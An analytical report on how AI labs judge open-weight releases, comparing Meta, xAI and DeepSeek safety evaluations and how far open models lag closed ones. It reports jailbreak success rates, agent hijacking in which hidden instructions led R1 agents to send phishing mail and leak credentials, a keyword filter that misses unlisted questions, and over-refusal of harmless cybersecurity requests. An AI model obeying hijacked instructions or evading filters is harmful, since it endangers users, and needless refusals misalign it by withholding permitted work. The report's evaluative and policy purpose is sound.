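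Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who already have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. It also restricts its 2025 framework to "net new" outcomes, which nobody could bring about with existing tools, including AI models. The framework therefore largely measures marginal risk, whereas OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 and Google compares its models with no generative AI at all.

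Let T be the capability someone needs to carry out a scenario. As before, O is the capability of the best open model and M is that of the model Meta wants to release, both after hostile modification. If open models are the only alternative, then M uniquely enables the scenario when

**O < T ≤ M**

Once any open model can enable a threat scenario, no later model can uniquely enable it. If two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same week and publish both, neither model uniquely enables the scenario, because the other would be enough. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* also asks whether a model counts as uniquely enabling a scenario if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing.

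Meta argues that if its model does not uniquely enable an essential step, that step is still a barrier to the catastrophe. This is true only if nothing else has removed the barrier. If a rival's model already has, Meta's model does not uniquely enable the step, but the public is still in danger.

The rule makes more sense as a guide for a single company, because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can download an equally dangerous one. But to apply it, the company needs good evidence about the rival model, including how capable it becomes after modification and how many people can run it.

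Meta gives no numerical thresholds for uplift because, it says, the science of evaluation is not yet good enough. Senior managers make the final assessment. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the commitment as very high-level and the bar for cyber outcomes as very high. One such outcome is the fully automated compromise of a company network that follows the best security practices.

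### Llama 4's tests

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of two models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. According to a passage of the model card quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company policies, Meta had testers try to provoke harmful answers and consulted specialists. Meta lists weapons, child safety and cyberattacks as areas of particular attention.

According to the card, Meta used expert-designed tests to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack. In cybersecurity, it tested whether the models could automate attacks and find and exploit vulnerabilities, and concluded that they did not plausibly enable a catastrophe. The card gave no scores or expert baselines for these tests and did not mention fine-tuning a version to be dangerous. Meta's framework called for testers to account for tools an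 attacker might add, but did not expressly require hostile fine-tuning.

A year later, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) included some scores for Maverick as a comparison. Maverick scored 26.1 per cent on SecureBio's virology test, on which the average expert had scored about 22 per cent. It scored zero on three of five tasks using computational biology tools, and it scored below the open model Kimi K2.5 on nearly every biology and chemistry test that Meta reported for both.

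These results suggest that Llama 4 was weaker than the open models of 2026. They do not show what Meta knew when it released the model, or how much an attacker could have improved it by fine-tuning.

### Filters that a user can leave out

Meta also offered free protective tools with Llama 4. Llama Guard is a separate model that, according to NVIDIA, labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe and lists the kinds of content that broke the rules. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to manipulate the model, and Code Shield for insecure code.

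On the catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta recommends that developers deploy these tools and notes that its demonstration programs include them by default. Anyone who runs the weights another way has to add them. ConductAtlas's *Llama 4 Model Card* notes that Meta also makes developers responsible for safety testing.

The tools limit what people can get from products built on Llama, but they do not lower O, because someone intent on misuse will run the model without them.

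### Muse Spark and a new baseline

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model that runs its Meta AI assistant. It assessed the model under a revised policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A model now reaches High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta also redefined a net new outcome as one that nobody could bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". A model can therefore count as dangerous even if similar models are already available.

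Meta rated Muse Spark High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. The most direct evidence came from 44 tasks that Meta developed with the AI company Faculty. Each task represents a bottleneck that might stop a real attacker, either in the science or in planning and carrying out the attack. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points on an expert's marking scheme. It gave the tasks to a helpful-only Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models.

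| Tasks at least "possibly enabled" | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Operational execution | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

In total, Muse Spark reached the mark on 30 tasks and open model A on 29. Given these results, Muse Spark could hardly have counted as unique under the 2025 framework, and a study that gave its control group open model A might have found little uplift. Under the new baseline, Meta had to add safeguards.

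The near-tie is less certain than it appears from the scores. Meta used open model A to grade every answer, including model A's own, which may have raised that model's score. Meta also left out "critical failures", mistakes that might ruin an attempt, because its experts disagreed about how to define them. The models had no tools, so Meta regards the scores as a lower bound on what a full service with internet access could do.

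Meta also measured refusals. Meta AI refused 98 per cent of the prompts in BioTIER, a set of 501 requests about dangerous biology, while Kimi K2.5 refused 21 per cent. Reviewers had marked 87 of the 100 questions in SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about human pathogens as ones a model should refuse. Meta AI refused 94.3 per cent of those 87, and Kimi K2.5 refused none.

These figures can be used for a rough version of the comparison that OpenAI declined to run for gpt-oss. Muse Spark answers 55.7 per cent of the pathogen questions correctly and Kimi K2.5 answers 53.8 per cent. If those rates also hold for the questions Meta AI refuses, its refusals withhold about 46 correct answers. A user who put the same questions to Kimi K2.5 would get about 44, only about 2 fewer.

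Meta used different question formats to measure accuracy and refusals, so this is only an illustration. It also leaves out Meta's monitoring of persistent misusers. But people could get those answers from Kimi K2.5 without removing its refusals.

Meta AI's refusals held up well against a fixed set of known jailbreaks. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns did better against Muse Spark, succeeding 44.6 per cent of the time on a broader set of prohibited requests. The safeguards also increased wrongful refusals for ordinary users. In Meta's tests, Meta AI in its default mode refused 30.3 per cent of harmless cybersecurity requests, compared with 11 per cent for Muse Spark without the surrounding system.

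Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning of Muse Spark because it assumed that users would have no access to the weights. That is reasonable for a closed service, but the assessment therefore could not justify releasing the weights. Under the new framework, Meta must consider attackers who can retrain an open-weight model, and must itself train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate the upper limit of its capability.

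### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse and released under the Apache 2.0 licence.

In the model card *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta says Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under its framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Glimmer is therefore exempt from the framework's rules on preparedness reports and on training open models in dangerous subjects, which apply to Frontier AI. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it moderate or lower in every area.

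Meta published scores for several biology tests. Together with the Muse Spark report, they put five models on roughly the same scale:

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Muse Spark | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.2% | 41.5% | 50.6% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens | 44.9% | 52.3% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology | 26.1% | 37.0% | 43.5% | 49.7% | 48.0% |
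| Debugging laboratory procedures | 64.7% | 80.2% | 75.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% |

All of these models except Muse Spark have open weights. Kimi K3 beat Muse Spark on two of the four tests, although Meta ran the tests for its two documents months apart. The table also provides some of the information that Google left out for Gemma 4.

Meta reasons that Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats because it is about as capable as other models of its size and less capable than larger open ones. The new framework had moved away from this kind of marginal-risk argument. Meta also ran its bottleneck tests on Glimmer, which are better evidence of absolute risk, but published only the rating. It had published the Muse Spark totals without revealing the tasks, so it could presumably have done the same for Glimmer.

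For cybersecurity, Meta inferred Glimmer's rating from that of the stronger Muse Spark, much as Google relied on its larger models to clear Gemma 3. The margin looks wide, since Muse Spark completed none of Meta's ten test attacks on multi-machine networks. Meta based the rating on capability alone, so it does not depend on refusals that a user could remove. The inference assumes that fine-tuning would not close the gap. OpenAI's results with gpt-oss give that assumption some support, because fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking scores. Meta could not make the same inference for biology, because Muse Spark had reached High there before safeguards were applied.

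Meta does not mention a maliciously fine-tuned version of Glimmer in the card. It also does not report biology results with a browser, even though it designed Glimmer for tool use and reports a strong score on a web research test. A browser had helped gpt-oss considerably in biology.

### Why Meta opened one and kept the other closed

Meta's safety documents contain a good reason to keep Muse Spark closed, although Meta does not give it as its reason. The company lowered the model's rating from High partly by monitoring users over time and deterring persistent misuse, and it could do neither if it released the weights.

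Meta's case for opening Glimmer is mainly that the model runs on consumer hardware without a network connection, so people can keep their data private and avoid paying for a cloud service. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, arguing that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI.

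As the title indicates, Meta also planned to open Muse Spark 1.2. If that model is as capable in biology as the first Muse Spark, Meta will need either safeguards that still work once the weights are public, such as removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, or a good argument that the original High rating was too cautious. The framework also requires Meta to update its preparedness report when it opens a closed model.

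### Grok 2.5 and the filters on Grok 4

xAI released the Grok 2.5 weights on 23 August 2025. Musk described it as the company's best model of the previous year and said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Earlier in 2025 he had explained that xAI generally opens a model once its successor is fully available. That is a schedule, and xAI did not present it as a safety assessment.

xAI wrote its own licence for the model. It allowed people to fine-tune Grok 2.5 but not to use it to train other general-purpose models. The download page explained how to run the model, which needed eight powerful graphics processors, but xAI does not appear to have published a misuse evaluation with the weights.

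That same week, xAI published a model card for the closed Grok 4 and a new version of its risk management framework. xAI described filters that check users' requests to Grok 4 and block those related to biological and chemical weapons. In the framework, it set a target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests that its models are supposed to refuse. These measures do not constrain someone running a downloaded copy of Grok 2.5.

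xAI may have tested Grok 2.5 privately, either before offering it as a closed service in 2024 or before releasing the weights. The lack of a published test does not show that nobody ran one. It does mean that outsiders cannot credit xAI with having measured the risk, or tell what it would have done if the result had been bad. For Llama 4 there is a little more to go on, because Meta at least described the tests it ran. Thin records of this kind were common, as RAND's survey of open-weight releases found.

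### When age is a good reason

A model's age helps justify releasing its weights if open models have since overtaken it. Grok 2.5 was probably behind several open models by August 2025, when people could already download gpt-oss and Kimi K2. If so, releasing it added little risk and was consistent with xAI valuing the filters on Grok 4, provided that Grok 4 was well ahead of the open models.

Waiting does not guarantee this. If a company is 18 months ahead of the best open model and releases its own model after 12 months, it still moves open models forward by 6 months. A company with a larger lead would have to wait longer. An old model can also be unusually good at one dangerous task or easier to run than newer rivals, though Grok 2.5 was probably not easier to run, given the hardware it needed.

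Meta's uniqueness test and xAI's schedule therefore both depend on how the model compares with the alternatives on the day of release. Neither shows that the model is safe in absolute terms. xAI could have supported its decision by removing Grok 2.5's refusals, fine-tuning it as an attacker might, and comparing it with gpt-oss and Kimi K2 modified in the same way. It could have used the biology and hacking tests it was already running on Grok 4.

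## DeepSeek-R1 with and without its hosted filter

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. It also runs R1 as an online service with a filter around the model. OpenAI and Google put safeguards on one model and released the weights of another, so their test results cannot separate the effect of the safeguards from the difference between the models. DeepSeek could test the same model with and without the filter, and it reported the results in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in Nature in September 2025.

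The comparison came too late to affect the release. DeepSeek took some of the scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, about three months after the weights went online.

### How the filter works

After each exchange, DeepSeek's software compares the user's message with a list of keywords common in risky conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, with instructions to act as a content reviewer. V3 checks the answer against 11 standards and lists any violations. The service then decides whether to withdraw the exchange.

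OpenAI's biology monitor has a similar two-stage design. The weak point in DeepSeek's version is the keyword list, because V3 never reviews a dangerous answer if the question contained none of the listed words. In both steps, DeepSeek checks one conversation at a time, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic also look for users who make repeated attempts.

The standards cover much more than catastrophic misuse. One warns V3 about jailbreaks, and another forbids help with weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking. Others forbid profanity, earthquake predictions and unverified investment tips, or require answers to comply with local laws and policies. DeepSeek built a general content filter for a consumer service, much broader than Anthropic's classifiers.

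R1 has some safety training of its own. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a separate model that scored R1's answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used this kind of scoring only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because it found that R1 might learn to exploit the scoring model over a longer run. This may be one reason R1 depends so much on the filter.

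### The questions and the comparison models

DeepSeek wrote its own main test. It divided unsafe content into 28 subcategories under four headings: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethical problems. For each subcategory it wrote 20 questions in Chinese and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. A version of GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. An answer counted as safe if it responded to the question and pointed out the risks. In a sample, GPT-4o's labels matched human judgement more than 95 per cent of the time.

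For the adversarial test, DeepSeek randomly combined the same questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. It ran both tests on R1 and V3, with and without the filter, and on four models from other developers.

| Model or service | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, plain questions | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
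| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |

### How many unsafe answers the filter removes

On plain questions, R1 alone gave 25.2 unsafe answers per hundred. With the filter it gave 8.5.

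**Unsafe answers removed per hundred = 25.2 − 8.5 = 16.7**

The filter therefore removed about two-thirds of the unsafe answers. Refusals on the same questions rose by 21.7 per hundred, 5 more than the drop in unsafe answers. If the filter only turns answers into refusals, those 5 extra refusals replaced answers that the judge would have called safe.

For every hundred jailbreak prompts, the filter removed 81.6 unsafe answers, or 95 per cent of the unsafe total, along with about 4 safe ones. An attacker who used one of DeepSeek's templates on the hosted service would have got fewer unsafe answers than someone who asked plainly. Perhaps the templates contain words on the keyword list, or perhaps they are easy for V3 to recognise. DeepSeek gave the judge somewhat different instructions for the jailbreak test, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable.

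These were fixed templates. A person who studied the filter and adjusted their wording until a request got through would probably do better, as the UK AI Security Institute did against OpenAI's layered safeguards. The loss of safe answers is also specific to this test, in which every question was about something sensitive, so it doesn't show how often the filter interrupts people with ordinary requests.

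DeepSeek wrote both the questions and the keyword list, so the filter might be unusually well suited to the test. DeepSeek also used six public benchmarks, including Simple Safety Tests, which covers subjects such as scams and self-harm; BBQ, which measures social bias; and XSTest, which also tests whether a model refuses harmless questions. It reported separate results with and without the filter for only one of them, HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that other researchers assembled. The filter raised R1's HarmBench safety score from 35.0 to 89.3, so it also works on questions that DeepSeek did not write. HarmBench alone accounts for the rise in R1's average over the six benchmarks, from 85.9 to 95.0.

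DeepSeek attributes the low HarmBench score to copyright, since R1 would write out song lyrics on request. That may be part of the reason, but without the filter R1 also did worse than every other model on DeepSeek's own questions about illegal behaviour, giving unsafe answers to 28.9 per cent of them. The filter cut this to 6.6 per cent. DeepSeek's description of R1's handling of such questions as exceptionally good fits only the filtered service.

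The results were similar in other languages. DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 of them and gave full marks for a safe answer, four-fifths for a refusal and nothing for an unsafe answer. R1 scored 74.2 per cent alone and 85.9 per cent with the filter, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.3 per cent.

### Comparing a bare model with a service

DeepSeek rates the safety of R1 without the filter as moderate and comparable to that of GPT-4o. The two models are close on plain questions and across the 50 languages tested. With jailbreaks, however, R1 without the filter gave unsafe answers 85.9 per cent of the time, compared with 30.4 per cent for GPT-4o.

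Even this comparison is not like for like, because DeepSeek measured the combined effect of training and whatever filters were in place for other companies' models. Filtered R1 is the fairer match for o1 or Claude, and it does well in that comparison. Outsiders can't tell from these figures how o1 would behave without its outer safeguards, which DeepSeek suspects are strict because o1 refused so often.

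V3 is a better comparison for R1 alone, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. With jailbreaks, V3 gave unsafe answers 36.4 per cent of the time, less than half R1's rate. The filter brought both rates below 5 per cent. Testing only the hosted service would therefore make R1 seem nearly as safe as V3, which is far from true of the downloaded weights.

Part of R1's safety problem is the reasoning it writes out before answering. When DeepSeek hid that reasoning on HarmBench, the unfiltered score rose from 35.0 to 58.0, which suggests that the reasoning often contained unsafe material even when the final answer did not. Anyone running the weights can read all of it. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), an independent study, also found that R1 was riskier than V3, that DeepSeek's models handle direct harmful questions well but jailbreaks poorly,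 and that their safety differs considerably between Chinese and English.

### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders found R1's weakness to jailbreaks within weeks of its release. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 HarmBench prompts on R1 and it blocked none of them.

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a larger evaluation covering R1, its May update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of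 the three DeepSeek models.

The announcement is openly political, and in it the US commerce secretary calls relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But its figure of 94 per cent is close to the 85.9 per cent that DeepSeek itself reports for R1 without the filter. It is far above the 4.3 per cent that DeepSeek measured for its hosted service, as one would expect if CAISI tested the weights without the filter.

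For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested a later DeepSeek model, V4, as a comparison. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without outer safeguards, but left the American models' outer safeguards on for the same tests. CAISI acknowledges that DeepSeek's own service might give different results. Its method is right for estimating what a person can get from a download, but it provides little evidence about the safety of DeepSeek's app.

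The 2025 evaluation also covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on leading American models. In simulations, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. DeepSeek's filter might not help much against hijacking, since it starts by searching the user's message for keywords, and in these attacks the user's message is harmless.

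### People the filter cannot reach

By the time the Nature paper came out, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek's filter covers none of these copies. The number of users is certainly lower than the number of downloads, since one person can download a model many times.

DeepSeek advises developers who build services on R1 to add a similar filter and adapt its standards to their needs. They have most of what they need to do so, because DeepSeek published the reviewer's instructions in full and V3 is also an open model. Following this advice helps a company protect its customers, but someone who wants to misuse R1 can leave the filter out, just as they could leave out Meta's tools for Llama.

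Anyone can download the model that DeepSeek hosts, so the best open model (O) is at least as capable as the hosted one (C), and the formula for the value of safeguards gives zero. DeepSeek's filter removes 81.6 unsafe answers per hundred under attack, but by this measure it prevents no severe harm, because a serious misuser can get the same answers from a downloaded copy.

The formula is slightly exaggerated. Few people own machines that can run a model as large as R1, and many people who type a dangerous question into an app would give up when the answer disappeared. But other companies host DeepSeek's models on their own servers, so someone who wants to misuse them does not necessarily need the hardware.

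DeepSeek has good reasons to run the filter even if it doesn't prevent a catastrophe. The filter keeps offensive or illegal material away from ordinary users, the standards require compliance with local law, and the Chinese government has issued safety requirements for generative AI services.

R1 may also weaken safeguards on other models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) used R1 to write jailbreaks, which worked on R1 itself and on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These results don't establish that the approach would work on closed models, but if it did, an open release would raise R, the help that a misuser gets from a guarded model, as well as O.

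### Unsafe answers and severe harm

DeepSeek counted how many answers were unsafe but did not measure how much they would help someone cause harm. Its questions range from family ethics to cybercrime, and an insult counts as much as instructions for an attack. A vague answer to a dangerous question could also count as much as a precise one.

In later tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, and found that jailbreaks often reduced it. If they did the same to R1, the 85.9 per cent would overstate how much useful help the jailbreaks extracted. But DeepSeek warns that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability makes such plans more practical.

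DeepSeek also acknowledges that fine-tuning can remove R1's protections, but its safety report has no results for a copy fine-tuned this way. Fine-tuning might not make R1 much more compliant, since it already refused only 1.9 per cent of the time with a jailbreak. But fine-tuning could still make the model more capable, which OpenAI tried to measure for gpt-oss.

DeepSeek may know more about frontier risks than it has published. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cites a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company completed an internal evaluation of those risks. The evaluation's scope, timing and results remain private.

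## How long open models have trailed closed ones

DeepSeek publishes the same model that it hosts, so its filter withholds nothing from people who can use a downloaded copy. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, so their safeguards can restrict access to a capability until an open model of similar capability appears (when O reaches C in the formula for the value of safeguards). Most recent estimates put this delay at two to seven months, depending on the capability and how researchers measure the delay.

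### Matching scores to dates

The usual method is to take an open model's score on some test and look up when a closed model first did as well.

**Delay = date the open model came out − date a closed model first reached its score**

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal project (yaroslavvb, 2026), measures the delay using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so an open model can trail by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best closed one.

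The delay is shortest on the day an open model is released, then grows until the next good one arrives. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary from December 2026, reports that the engineer Sebastian Raschka tracked open releases on a fixed version of the same company's index. Most trailed closed models by two to six months, and DeepSeek-R1 trailed by 130 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 only 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and the delay had grown to 93 days.

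The research organisation Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the open model with the highest score on its general index and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The length of the delay depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the delay rose to six months.

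The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly above the 150.0 that GPT-5 scored in August 2025. The lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5's release, but five if counted from November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 and closed models first moved clearly past Kimi K2.6's level. The longer count better indicates how long GPT-5's own safeguards had an advantage, at least by this general measure.

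Epoch AI gives two further reasons its estimate of the lag may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. And closed developers do not always release their best models, so the real frontier may be ahead of anything in the index.

### Estimates for cybersecurity

A general index is a poor guide to how long a safeguard against hacking will matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking capability directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways.

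The first test had 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained beginner could do to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

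The second test used simulated networks in which the model had to carry out a whole attack. One network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model in cybersecurity even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

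Together the tests show a delay of four to seven months. AISI's internal tests had shown a delay of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI cautions against applying the result to other capabilities. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so a determined user might get somewhat better results from them.

Newer estimates cover GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. The US government's CAISI put it about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of cyber tests, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag for the same model, using a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index.

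The delay looks even longer for attacks with many dependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports on tests by the company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once. This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded from an open model. Irregular saw closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which implies a delay of about eight months.

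| Source | Capability | Open model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a strict match |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Whole network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI | Separate cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
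| CAISI, cited by Kumari | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### Why the tests disagree

Cyber capability does not consistently spread faster or slower than general capability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, but on Epoch AI's two indexes, open models appear to trail further in cybersecurity than overall.

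One cause is that some tests have become too easy to separate the models. In the CAISI results, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent on a set of advanced school mathematics problems, and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's much stronger closed model, scored 95.0. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1. Open models will therefore look closer to closed ones on an index with many tests like the mathematics set than on one with many like the translation test.

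Public tests can also overstate the ability of a model that was trained on the test material. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, which would put it about two months behind. But CAISI found the model significantly weaker on a private software test than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old.

Models can also pass hacking tests built on well-known open-source code partly by remembering the code. Irregular used AI to help review transcripts of GLM-5.3's successful attempts to find planted flaws, and found that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of them. Closed models also draw on memorised code, as Help Net Security notes, so it isn't obvious whether this makes the gap between open and closed models look larger or smaller.

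### Biology and SaferAI's refusal results

There is no comparable figure in months for biology. The closest evidence is an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a non-profit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. Those two models came out in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, so GLM-5.2's capability would date from some time before April, but "a few months" is too imprecise to use in the formula.

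The refusals are more informative. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. For an ordinary user with those tasks, the open model was therefore more useful, even though the closed one was probably more capable. A safeguard has value when C is high and R is low, as they are here, and the remaining question is how far O falls short of C.

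CAISI's results were less uniform. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused during ten long exercises in developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. SaferAI's result may therefore depend partly on how innocent its tasks looked.

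Meta's biology tests give a rough estimate of how far open models trailed one closed model, Muse Spark, which came out in April 2026. Kimi K3 did about as well on Meta's question sets, and its developer had announced that it would release the weights at the end of July, so the delay would be under four months. But an unnamed open model had already nearly matched Muse Spark on Meta's bottleneck tasks, so the delay for that capability may have been close to zero. Muse Spark was not necessarily the best closed model in biology, and the delay behind the leader could be longer.

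### When closed models jump ahead

Capability does not rise smoothly, so how far open models trailed closed ones in the past can be a poor predictor of how far they will trail in future. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 27 per cent of a set of capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76 per cent in November.

If an open model had matched GPT-5's 27 per cent the day before the November release, the measured delay would have been three months both that day and the next. But the gap between open and closed scores would have grown overnight from zero to 49 percentage points. The delay measures how old the open model's level of ability is, while a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know how long open models will take to reach the next level.

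AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and does not claim that open models will match them within the lag it had estimated. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for a browser component, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent. A joint British and American evaluation then found Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models, which averaged 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder.

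At that point one might have expected the delay to lengthen a good deal, but GLM-5.3 arrived within weeks.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company withheld the model from commercial release. Selected organisations could use it for defence through a programme called Project Glasswing. The main safeguard was restricted access, which someone without an account cannot get around with a jailbreak.

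Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while it tested and strengthened its controls. If the weights came out on schedule, on 28 August, the calculation is:

**28 August − 7 April = 143 days, or a little under five months**

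Z.ai's own precaution accounted for 14 of those days. By then its model, GLM-5.3, was close to Mythos Preview on at least one measure. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in warning about open ones, but it said its findings broadly matched CAISI's. The stronger reason for doubt is that ExploitBench covers only one kind of work. If Barry's six to seven months are counted back from the release of the weights, they reach January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By that measure, open models had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview, and the protection lasted longer than 143 days.

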